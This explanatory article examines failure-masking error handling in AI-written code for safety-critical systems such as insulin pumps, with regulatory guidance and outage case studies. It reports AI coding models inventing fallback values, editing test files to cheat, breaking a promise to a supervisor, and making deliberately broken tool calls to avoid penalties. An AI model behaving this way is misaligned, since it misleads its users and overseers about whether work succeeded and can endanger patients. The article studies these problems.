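# Failure-masking error handling in AI-written code for safety-critical software

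## Failure-masking code and how safety-critical software should respond to errors

An AI coding assistant is a tool, built on a large language model, that writes or changes program code. Programmers call it a coding agent when it carries out whole tasks by itself. One complaint about these tools is that they write failure-masking code, which responds to an error in a way that hides it from other parts of the program, the people operating the system or the software that monitors it. Hidden errors are often tolerable in a web shop, but often not in safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can contribute to death, injury or serious damage, because a nurse or a backup system may need to be alerted to the error.

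A medical device or a car cannot stop for every error. Some systems have to keep running with reduced functionality, and code that does this properly can look much like code that hides a failure.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a design mistake or a broken wire. A fault can stay dormant for years until some input activates it. When one component fails, its failure reaches the next component as a fault, and the sequence from fault to error to failure starts again one level up.

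An insulin controller shows the chain at work. The version used here and below is a simplified illustration, not a real dosing algorithm. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, the controller calculates a correction dose and a pump delivers it:

dose = max(0, (glucose − target) / sensitivity)

The target is 110 mg/dL. The sensitivity is 50 mg/dL per unit, so one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. At a reading of 250 mg/dL, the formula gives 2.8 units. At 90 mg/dL it gives −0.4 units, which the floor at zero changes to no dose because a pump cannot remove insulin. *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation*, a paper on advisory dosing software, uses the same correction formula and floor. Commercial controllers add much more, such as predictions of future glucose levels.

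Now the sensor stops replying, and the function that reads it returns the last number it received, 250. The patient's true value has since fallen to 90. The fault is the line of code that returns the old number, which was dormant while the sensor worked. The error is the stale 250 in the controller's memory. The failure is the delivery of 2.8 units to a patient who needed none. By the controller's formula, that dose lowers glucose by 140 mg/dL, which is more than the patient's current level of 90.

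Avižienis and colleagues call an error detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if nothing does. The timeout began as a detected error, because the sensor's driver detected that no reply had come. The code that returned 250 discarded that signal and left a latent error. Masking an error this way differs from fault tolerance, the established practice of preventing failures in the presence of faults. A second, working sensor would have prevented the failure by giving the controller the true value, whereas returning the old reading only suppressed the warning.

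### How programs report errors

Python and many other modern languages use exceptions to signal that an operation has failed. An exception interrupts normal execution and passes up the chain of callers until something handles it.

```python
try:
    glucose = sensor.query(timeout=5)   # raises TimeoutError if no reply comes
except TimeoutError:
    alarm.sound("No reply from glucose sensor")
    raise                               # pass the exception on to the caller
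```

C has no exceptions. A function that can fail usually returns a status code, and the caller has to look at it.

```c
int glucose = 0;
int status = read_glucose(sensor, &glucose);   /* 0 means success */
if (status != 0) {
    sound_alarm(ALARM_SENSOR);
    return status;
}
```

An unhandled exception ends a Python program, so hiding an error there takes extra code. In C, if the programmer forgets the `if`, the program carries on with whatever value `glucose` already held, in this case zero. A missing check can therefore mask a failure as thoroughly as a badly written handler.

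### The common masking patterns

The bluntest pattern is the empty catch-all.

```python
try:
    dose_log.save(units)
except Exception:
    pass
```

`except Exception` is a broad exception handler that catches almost every kind of error, including those its author did not foresee. `pass` means "do nothing". If the disk is full, the record of the dose is lost, and any later calculation of how much insulin is still active in the body will omit that dose. If the error is a misspelled name inside `save`, this code hides that too.

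Slightly more elaborate code returns a default value.

```python
try:
    return sensor.query(timeout=5)
except Exception:
    return 0
```

This is a silent fallback, a substitute value or action used after an error with no signal that it is a substitute. With a glucose value of 0, the formula gives a negative dose and the controller withholds insulin. That happens to be right if the true value is 90, but if it is 250, the patient needs 2.8 units and gets none until the sensor recovers. The dosing paper adds a low-glucose warning to its formula because the floor at zero would otherwise hide a low reading. An invented 0 would set off such a warning falsely, and a patient whose glucose was already high might respond by taking sugar.

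A default can also sit in an ordinary lookup, for data that must exist.

```python
sensitivity = patient.get("sensitivity", 50)
```

If the entry is missing, the program uses 50, which doubles every correction dose for a patient whose real sensitivity is 100. The code has no exception handler, so a reviewer who searches it for `except` will not find the problem.

Then there is the warning that nobody acts on.

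```python
try:
    pump.deliver(units)
except PumpError as err:
    log.warning("delivery failed: %s", err)
return "delivered"
```

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, gives an example of a function that tries to save some data, logs a warning if the save fails, and returns the status "ok" either way. The log therefore records a failure that the calling code sees as a success.

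The last pattern is invented placeholder data.

```python
except TimeoutError:
    return [108, 111, 110, 112]    # sample readings
```

On a screen this may be the worst of the five, because the graph shows a patient in excellent control.

Failure-masking error handling predates AI-written code. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (de Pádua and Shang, 2017) searched 16 open-source Java and C# projects for anti-patterns that earlier researchers had named, among them "Catch and Do Nothing", "Catch and Return Null" and "Dummy Handler" (a handler that only logs or displays something). Each anti-pattern appeared in at least one project. Handlers for a generic exception type were common, at 31.9% of handlers in the median project, while empty handlers were rare. The paper interprets a generic handler as a sign that the developer did not know which exceptions to expect,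 and therefore did not know how to handle them.

All these patterns violate what Parris calls failure truthfulness, the principle that a system's output should accurately represent whether it has succeeded or failed internally. Besides exception handlers, the framework's 15 checks cover start-up code that catches a failure and continues, background tasks that nothing supervises, and functions that return an empty value, which could mean either "there is no data" or "the lookup failed". Most of the checks use static analysis, which examines source code automatically without running it. Parris concedes that some of the behaviour the checks flag is intentional, so the code's structure alone does not show whether it masks a failure.

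### Telling a masked failure from a degraded mode

Here is the insulin controller again, with a different response to the same timeout.

```python
def read_glucose():
    try:
        value, taken_at = sensor.query(timeout=5)
    except TimeoutError:
        return Reading(status="TIMEOUT", mg_dl=None, taken_at=None)
    return Reading(status="OK", mg_dl=value, taken_at=taken_at)

def control_step():
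    r = read_glucose()
    if r.status == "OK" and now() - r.taken_at <= MAX_AGE:
        pump.deliver(correction_dose(r.mg_dl))
    else:
        alarm.sound("No current glucose reading. Check with a meter.")
        event_log.save(r)
        pump.run_preset_basal()
```

The reading now includes a status and a timestamp. The status stops the controller from mistaking a missing value for a real one. The timestamp lets it detect when a sensor replies promptly with old data, which would not raise an exception. When there is no current reading, the device sounds an alarm, records the event and delivers insulin at a basal rate, a slow background supply that the patient and clinician agreed on beforehand. The handler catches only the timeout, so unforeseen errors still propagate to a supervising routine that can deal with them.

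Like the version that returned 250, this version continues after an error and uses a substitute. But this one is a degraded mode, meaning planned, reduced operation after a fault. It differs from the earlier version in four ways: the developers specified the response beforehand, the system signals it to somebody who can act, it is limited in time, and the hazard analysis justifies it. In a hazard analysis, developers list the ways a system could hurt someone and decide how to control each.

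Regulators already ask for most of this. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust a therapy automatically from a sensor's readings. In an example close to the one above, a sensor disconnects, and the device notifies the user while it continues the drug at a pre-determined level. FDA wants the user to learn why the mode changed, which mode the device is now in and how to intervene. It treats the event log separately, as a way to find the cause afterwards, which is a good reason not to accept a log entry as the signal. It also recommends that manufacturers test their fallback modes, check that users can carry out the tasks those modes require, and verify how the device responds to sensor dropout and actuator failure. Deliberately causing such errors during testing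 is called fault injection.

That guidance is not binding, but FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) is, and it goes further on hazard analysis. It requires manufacturers of automated insulin controllers to show that the controller maintains safe therapy when it loses contact with the sensor or pump and when contact returns. The controller must store a record of malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. The manufacturer must also trace every hazard to a control and validate each control in the final design. The handler that returned 250 could not be traced to a hazard because nobody had decided on it.

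Time limits come more from engineering practice than from either FDA text. ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes care and education specialists, compares how the insulin systems on the market respond when sensor data stop arriving.

| System | Response to missing sensor data | Limit or way back |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a basal rate from the algorithm, without adjusting it to glucose | The user must enter a meter reading before a countdown ends, or the pump goes to manual mode |
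| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives a basal rate from the algorithm, without adjusting it to glucose | Full automation resumes when data return |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | After 20 minutes, reverts to the programmed basal rates | Automation resumes when data return |
| twiist | After more than 15 minutes without data, reverts to the programmed basal rates within 30 minutes | Automation resumes when data return |
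| iLet | Asks the user for meter readings and doses from those | After 72 hours it stops delivering insulin until the sensor reconnects |

Most of these systems let the algorithm keep working for 15 to 30 minutes without new data. A separate limit applies to how long the fallback may last. The iLet's fallback can run for up to three days, while a preset basal rate can run until the data come back.

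For a limited time, one commercial pump behaves much like the masking handler. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Gaps in the CGM Trend Graph with FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus*, a support page for the t:slim X2, explains that automated dosing continues for up to 20 minutes after the sensor disconnects. During that time, the pump can only be using readings it already has. But it shows three dashes in place of the number, missed readings can leave a gap in the graph, and automation stops after 20 minutes. Returning the last reading is defensible under those conditions, but not in a function that does so indefinitely and shows 250 on the screen.

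The same few lines can therefore be a degraded mode in one device and a masked failure in another. Which one they are depends largely on documents and hardware outside the source file, so neither a person nor a machine can apply the whole test from the code alone.

A fallback mode can pass the test on paper and still fail in use. FDA's *Ventilator Software Correction* describes a "sensor fail mode" that the HAMILTON-C6 ventilator can enter while staff clear a patient's airway. In three software versions, the ventilator might never leave this mode and restart ventilation after staff reconnected the patient.

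### Safe states, and when stopping is safe

Whether a system should stop or carry on after a fault depends on its safe state, the condition of the whole system in which a detected fault cannot cause unacceptable harm. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, uses the definition from the car industry standard ISO 26262, which is an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk in case of a failure.

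The safe state for a radiotherapy machine is easy to identify. If the software can no longer track the dose, it should switch off the beam. The patient then misses part of a session, which staff can make up later, whereas a beam that stays on may do permanent damage. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only minor. People often treat the two as equivalent, and for a radiotherapy beam they nearly are, because a halt is a minor failure.

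Steering is different, and the safe response to a fault depends on the hardware. For the US road safety regulator, Becker, Brewer and colleagues analysed two generic designs in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*. Electric power steering keeps a mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels. If the electronics shut down, the driver can still steer with more effort, and the hazard is the sudden loss of assistance without warning. Full steer-by-wire has no such connection, so if its electronics stop responding, the driver loses control of the car's direction. Software for electric power steering can therefore shut itself off with a warning, but steer-by-wire has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. Steer-by-wire now has a standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems* (2026), but it covers only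 manual driving with the driver's hands on the wheel.

Even a loud alarm may not be enough to keep a patient safe when software fails. FDA's *Hamilton Medical Inc. Recalls HAMILTON-C1, C2, C3, T1 Ventilators for Software Issues* describes ventilators that could switch to an "ambient state" after more than 91 days of use in the setting for newborns without a restart. The ventilator stopped, but it didn't mask the failure, since it sounded an alarm and displayed a technical fault. FDA still put the recall in its most serious class because a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die unless someone immediately uses a hand-operated resuscitator. The manufacturer had received 80 complaints by then, with no injuries or deaths.

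Insulin delivery falls between these cases. Pumps routinely suspend delivery briefly when glucose is falling, so a short stop is harmless and sometimes the right treatment. Stopping for days is harmful, and ADCES calls a backup plan vital for iLet users whose sensor stays off for longer than 72 hours.

Fail-fast is the policy of stopping or reporting as soon as an assumption proves false. Applying it to individual functions rather than the whole system removes much of its apparent conflict with these cases. The function that reads the glucose sensor should report the timeout immediately and not make up a reading, while the pump as a whole should keep delivering insulin at the preset rate. The pump can do that only because the function reported the timeout. If the controller received a made-up reading of 250 instead, it would stay in its normal mode. Fail-fast doesn't determine how the whole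 system should respond to the error, so somebody has to design that response for the particular machine and patient.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about AI coding assistants. Some think assistants tend to hide faults they should report, possibly because their training rewards programs that do not crash. Others think software should often keep running, and that the bigger problem with assistants is that they leave out checks a careful engineer would have written. A third group thinks existing safety standards already address the problem through coding rules, hazard analysis and testing that apply to all code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

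## The case that AI assistants hide faults they should report

The best-known statement of this view is in two posts on X by Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI team. On 9 October 2025 he wrote that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He blamed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program, or grader, rewards the attempts that succeed. He jokingly asked readers to sign an "LLM welfare petition" for better rewards when exceptions occur. Several replies quoted the line "Division succeeded without known trauma" from his second post, which made fun of how an agent divides a by b.

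The posts contain no data. One reply asked to see the prompt behind the division code, but others described similar experiences. One user said all the recent major models "inject fake values to make sure the function can never fail". Another was happier with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the newest Claude model, after a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" in earlier versions.

Developers train models to avoid failures that a machine can easily detect, such as a crash or a failed test. A model can avoid these by writing correct code or by writing code that hides its failures. If training rewards both, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that nobody notices. An invented value that the code substitutes when something fails can pass tests and review and reach a patient, whereas a crash during development may delay a programmer by ten minutes.

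Programmers who make this argument complain that assistants put `try` blocks around code that has no reason to fail, check whether an object has an attribute that it must have, and supply defaults for dictionary entries that must exist, like the default sensitivity of 50 in the insulin example. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI tools, says fallbacks can mislead people who use agents to try out ideas. They ask for an algorithm, run a benchmark and rarely read the code line by line, so they may be measuring a toy fallback instead of the algorithm. His best guess is that agents add fallbacks because code with them succeeds more often during training, though he allows that a hidden instruction to the agent could be responsible.

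### A test with a missing column

Jamie Twiss ran a small test of the complaint in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026). Twiss is the chief executive of Carrington Labs, which builds credit-risk models. He wrote a short Python program that loads a table and adds 1 to a column the table doesn't have.

```python
df = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1   # there is no "index_value"
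```

Python stops with an error message that names the missing column. No change to the code can fix the problem, because the data are missing. Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, mostly variants of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and asked each to fix the error and return only finished code. He ran ten trials per model and classed an answer as helpful if it suggested that the column was probably missing, useless if it did little more than restate the question, and counterproductive if it did something like inventing data to avoid the error.

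| Model | What it did in ten trials |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Explained three times that the column was probably missing, despite the request for code only. Six times added handling that raised an error or filled the new column with an error message. Once repeated the original code |
| GPT-4.1 | Nine times printed the table's real columns and suggested checking whether the one in question was there |
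| GPT-5 | Ten times used the row number in place of the missing column |

GPT-5's version runs without an error and produces a column of plausible numbers. It contains no exception handler, so it is more like the dictionary default than the empty catch-all. If the missing column had held glucose readings, the program would have calculated with row numbers instead. Twiss repeated the test on Claude models and reported the same trend qualitatively, saying that newer models sometimes solved the problem and sometimes hid it.

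The contrast between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is unlikely to be due to chance. A result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, which would still be a large difference. The bigger weakness is that Twiss used a single, odd task. A programmer who writes `index_value` may well mean the table's index, which is pandas' name for its row numbers, so GPT-5's answer could be a reasonable guess at what the programmer meant to type. A column name such as `glucose` would have avoided this ambiguity. Twiss also scored the answers himself, and he described all ten of GPT-4's as useful even though one only repeated the broken code. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times.

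The request for code without commentary may matter most, because it ruled out the best answer, saying that the column does not exist. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in agents that answer questions using results from online databases, where some results are wrong but carry no error message. Even when a warning was attached to a suspect result, the agents usually gave a number. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Those agents were not writing programs, but they too had detected the problem, since many mentioned the warning and their stated confidence fell. Twiss's test may therefore partly measure what GPT-5 does when a user leaves it no way to object, although GPT-4 ignored the same instruction three times.

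### How rewards could teach a model to hide errors

The usual explanation starts with how developers train models to code. Suppose a model's task is to add a weekly report to the insulin program, and an attempt succeeds if it passes a set of tests. In some of the model's many attempts, the function that reads the glucose sensor raises an exception when the sensor doesn't respond, while in others the function returns 0.

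The training machine has no glucose sensor, so every call times out. If an attempt raises the exception, it crashes before producing a report. Attempts that return 0 finish, and they pass if the tests check only that the report has seven rows. The score does not distinguish an invented 0 from a measured one, so training makes the choices in the passing attempts, including returning 0, more likely. Over thousands of tasks, the model could learn a general habit of returning something whenever an operation fails.

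Suppose an error arises in a share p of tasks, and the tests check the affected value in a share q of those. Code that raises the error fails in a share p of tasks, while code that silently substitutes a default fails only when a test checks the value, which is a share pq. The incentive to hide errors is the difference, p(1 − q).

reward for raising the error = 1 − p

reward for a silent default = 1 − pq

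With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, raising the error earns 0.90 and the default earns 0.97. The numbers are made up, but the direction of the difference does not depend on them. In 90% of tasks no error arises and the two styles score the same. In 3% both fail, and in 7% only the default passes. Under these assumptions the default never does worse, so even a small p consistently pushes the model toward it.

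Better tests can favor reporting errors over hiding them, but only if they examine more than half of all error cases. Suppose that whenever the tests check the affected value, they also require an exception, so code that raises one passes. Raising the error then scores 1 − p(1 − q), which is 0.93 with the same numbers, still below the 0.97 for hiding it. The two scores are equal at q = 0.5.

The model leaves out some incentives against hiding faults. Coding agents run their programs while writing them, and exceptions show them where the bugs are, so hiding exceptions makes debugging harder. Graders can also score more than test results. The reward for Composer 2, a coding model from the AI code editor company Cursor, depended on the code's correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. A needless error handler should lose points on the last two.

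People who train such models describe this kind of opportunism. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about an earlier stage of that work, Federico Cassano of Cursor said that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and will try tricks to earn a better reward. The final score can also be too coarse to correct a single bad choice. In a post on Composer 2.5, Cursor explains that one faulty tool call among hundreds barely affects the reward for a long task. Cursor therefore added feedback at the step where a mistake occurred, and used it for coding style, among other things. An unnecessary `except` that breaks no test is just as hard to correct with a single final score.

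### Experiments on reward-seeking

The closest experimental evidence comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write what they believe a grader rewards, even when they believe users or developers want something else. They measured three coding habits: error handling, the choice between two ways of building lists, and the use of single or double quotation marks. For error handling, they compared a defensive style, which catches specific exceptions and returns a fallback, with a fail-fast style, which raises an error or stops at a failed check.

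The team changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, about 4,600 for each belief. One copy of a model read that OpenAI's grader rewards the defensive style while users prefer fail-fast code. A second copy read the reverse. Both then wrote programs, and the team compared how often each used the defensive style. If R is that share, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers defensive) − logit R(grader prefers fail-fast)

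where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). If the first copy wrote defensive code 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 2.77. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A gap of zero means that swapping the two preferences makes no difference.

The team applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and all three habits, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. The calculated probability of an increase was 1.000 whether the grader's rival was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but doubtful on the set most like everyday agent work, where its probability was only 0.60 to 0.81. The o3 results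 average the three habits, so it is not possible to tell from them how much error handling contributed.

Højmark and colleagues also tested error handling in two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained versions of both on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing unit tests without supervising how they did so. These versions learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, each cheating version adjusted its error handling more than the original model did to suit what it believed the grader preferred, and the difference was much larger for gpt-oss-120b. Beliefs about graders can therefore change how a model handles errors, and training on test results alone can strengthen the effect.

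Another experiment tested honesty about failure. The invented documents described agents that could either finish a blocked task by secretly breaking a rule or admit that they had failed. The o3 checkpoints then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to complete their task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's default rate, measured before it had read any of the documents, was also close to 87%.

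These results make the reward explanation more plausible but don't test it, because models in the experiment were told which style the grader favored. Under the reward explanation, they would learn without being told that fallbacks earn reward. Two details count mildly against the simplest version of this explanation. First, on short Python tasks, before any invented documents, the share of defensive code was about equally close to 0% or 100% at all four o3 checkpoints, so the later part of the run cannot have changed it much. But the early checkpoint had already gone through some reinforcement learning, and the habit may have formed by then. Second, on the promise-breaking task, Kimi K2.5 wrote almost no `try` blocks, whether or not it had learned to cheat on tests.

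The researchers also treated the choice between the two styles as a matter of taste. The defensive style includes fallbacks that a program reports properly, so it is broader than failure masking. Most of their tasks were short, and the o3 results come from a single training run.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly examines whether rewarding models for passing tests causes them to write code that masks failures. Such an experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks. One copy would be rewarded only for passing ordinary tests, while the other would also lose points whenever its code failed to report a deliberately caused error. Researchers would then count the masked failures in new code from each copy.

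### Imitation, user approval and system prompts

Models may copy the error handling that people write. *Exceptions as control flow*, a guide to bad habits in AI-written code, argues that the Python and JavaScript in training data are full of handlers that only suppress errors, and that tutorials recommend them, but it gives no counts. De Pádua and Shang's figures for Java and C# partly fit this explanation, since generic handlers were common in human code but empty ones were rare.

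Imitation alone does not easily explain the trend that Twiss reported. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both learned from large amounts of human code, yet only GPT-5 replaced the missing column every time. One task is weak evidence for a trend, but if the trend is real, something after the initial training on human text probably contributed. Imitation and reinforcement learning are also compatible explanations, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and human code contains many examples of the habit for a model to learn. The guide itself says that the agent's aim of making the task succeed compounds the habit.

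Twiss favours a different cause. His educated guess is that companies train on users' behaviour and count a suggestion as a success when the code runs and the user accepts it. He argues that as more inexperienced programmers began to use assistants, users accepted more bad code.

At least one company, Cursor, trains this way. It described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, a machine learning newsletter. Cursor serves a version of its Composer model to customers, turns their reactions into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. A reward might depend on whether the user kept an edit or sent an annoyed follow-up message. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, the method made edits 2.28% more likely to last and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%.

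Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make broken calls on purpose to avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. These behaviors don't involve exception handlers, but the broken calls resemble masked failures because they turn a failure into something the scoring system doesn't count. Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, since they are trying to get work done. That is true of faults they notice soon, such as a crash, which they may complain about. But an invented value can go unnoticed until long after the user has kept the edit. The arithmetic above then applies again, with q as the share of invented values that users notice in time.

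The remaining candidate is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor gives an agent before the user types anything. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers who build on that coding model, recommends a prompt with several instructions that could encourage masking. The agent should deliver working code, not just a plan, and if details are missing, it should "make reasonable assumptions and complete a working version of the feature". It should also persist until the task is done and not end by asking for clarification unless it is truly blocked. An agent that follows these instructions and finds no sensitivity entry for a patient might well treat 50 as a reasonable assumption.

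Running the same model on the same tasks with and without such instructions would test this cause. The database study made a similar comparison for answers and found a large effect. For error handling in code, the published prompts contain evidence on both sides.

### What vendors tell their models about error handling

In the same prompt, OpenAI forbids masking patterns, including "broad catches or silent defaults" and "success-shaped fallbacks", which are values that look like the result of a successful operation. The agent should pass errors on or make them visible. It should also not return early from a function on invalid input without a log entry or notification consistent with the rest of the code. OpenAI says it refined the prompt against internal tests of correctness, completeness and quality, among other things. GPT-5.3-Codex is no longer current, and OpenAI now publishes separate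 prompts for its GPT-6.2 models.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer. It offers developers a sample instruction against "error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen". Under that instruction, the model should trust internal code and check data only where it enters the system, from users or external services. The guide also says that Claude can focus too heavily on making tests pass, and suggests asking it to report faulty tests and impossible tasks instead of working around them.

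Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has run with nearly the same rule. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) notes that Anthropic does not publish the agent's system prompt, but users can see parts of it while the program runs. A copy that a user extracted, *Claude Code System Prompt*, contains the sentence about error handling and fallbacks almost word for word.

These prompts weaken the idea that vendors deliberately ask for fallbacks, at least in the versions that outsiders can read. They also suggest that the complaint has substance, since companies seldom write prompt rules about problems they have never seen. But a rule against silent defaults is consistent with all of the proposed causes, and it doesn't show how often a model would write such defaults without it. It also doesn't show that models obey, especially when the same prompt urges the agent to make assumptions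 and finish.

The two companies also object to different things, OpenAI to hidden errors and Anthropic mainly to unnecessary code. A model could follow Anthropic's rule by removing a useful check along with a useless one. The rule allows the insulin controller to handle a sensor timeout, because the timeout happens at the edge of the system. A dose corrupted by a memory fault inside the program is harder to classify. Most web developers would call that a scenario that can't happen, but a pump engineer may have to plan for it.

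## The case that software should keep running and that assistants check too little

The opposing view is that stopping on an error can itself cause a disaster, and that AI-written code more often lacks error handling than has too much of it. If both claims are right, teaching assistants to write fewer fallbacks could make safety-critical software more dangerous.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 4 km. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inquiry board traced the loss to how the navigation software responded to a single number.

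Two inertial reference units measured the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. One was active, the other was on standby, and both ran the same software. Part of that software aligned the units before launch. It had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because, on the older Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 4 had used the feature once, in 1989.

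The alignment code converted a 64-bit floating-point number, related to horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number no longer fitted. The conversion raised an exception that no surrounding code handled, so each unit reported the failure on the data bus, stored the details in permanent memory and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any exception.

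The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit had sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer then swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

Each unit detected the error, reported it, saved a record for investigators and stopped, which is roughly what a fail-fast policy requires. The board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and it blamed a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware faults. Suppose a random fault stops a unit on one flight in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both units stop on only one flight in a million, so shutting down a faulty unit is sensible. But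 a design error in shared software stops both units whenever the flight path triggers it, so the second unit adds no protection against it.

The board recommended that sensors never stop sending "best effort data". It also wanted engineers to confine exceptions to the task in which they arise, where technically feasible, and to devise backups.

Even a silent fallback would probably have saved the rocket. If the code had replaced the oversized number with 32,767 and reported nothing, the alignment result would have been wrong, but it served no purpose by then. This is evidence against the view that silent fallbacks are always worse than stopping. But somebody would have had to know that the substitute was harmless. The engineers identified seven variables whose conversion could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%,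 and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that they had checked this against any trajectory data. A proper analysis would also have shown that the alignment code could stop at lift-off, which is the board's first recommendation.

The best-effort data the board had in mind were real measurements, so an invented reading would not count. Both units still worked and could have kept estimating the rocket's orientation even though the alignment task had failed. The accident also ended with a masked failure, because the main computer treated a diagnostic pattern as a measurement, much as the insulin controller treated an invented 0 as a glucose value. Rejecting the pattern would have avoided the violent turn, though the rocket would still have had no guidance.

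### Two cloud outages in 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, people trying to reach its customers' sites saw error pages from 11:20 until about 14:30 UTC. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traced the trouble to a configuration file that lists the traits a machine learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a bot. The file normally lists about 60 traits, but a change to database permissions added duplicate entries that pushed it past the program's limit of 200.

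The program checked the limit and detected the problem. But the Rust code that received the error called `unwrap()`, which extracts a value from a result and aborts if the result is an error. Cloudflare's servers then answered requests with error pages.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of this program to a new one at the time, so the same bad file reached both. The new version aborted, while the old one kept carrying traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing, but those who used them to block bots turned away many real visitors. During the outage, engineers moved two of Cloudflare's own services back to the old version because its silent default did less damage than an abort.

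The zero still masked a failure. A customer's blocking rule could not distinguish a missing score from a real zero, so it treated people as bots. A score of "unknown" would have let each customer decide what to do with unscored visitors.

Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Its customer Ventrata republished Google's incident report on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added new quota checks and released them region by region, but no policy at that time triggered the new code, so the gradual release did not test it. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. The new code followed a null pointer, a reference to nothing, and had no error handling for that case,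 so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40. But in the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover.

A crash can hide a fault from the people who need to know about it if the alarm depends on the program that crashed, although people who favour stopping on errors usually argue that a crash is at least noticeable. Google's crash also disabled the service that publishes its incident reports, so the first report appeared about an hour late. Some customers lost their alarms along with everything else because they ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud.

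Neither company attributed the faulty code to an AI assistant, so the outages are evidence about how software should respond to errors but don't show what kind of code assistants write.

### What Cloudflare and Google changed

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, before it had finished responding to the first. About 28% of its web traffic failed for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had used an emergency switch to disable a rule, and code that ran afterwards tried to use an object that the rule would have created. The code didn't check that the object existed, and nobody had noticed this for many years. Cloudflare promised that its software would log the error when a configuration file was corrupt, then either return to settings known to work or let visitors through without a bot score.

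Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identified two places where the November failure could have stopped. The code that read the file should have had validated defaults. Failing that, the main program should have let traffic through when the bot module crashed.

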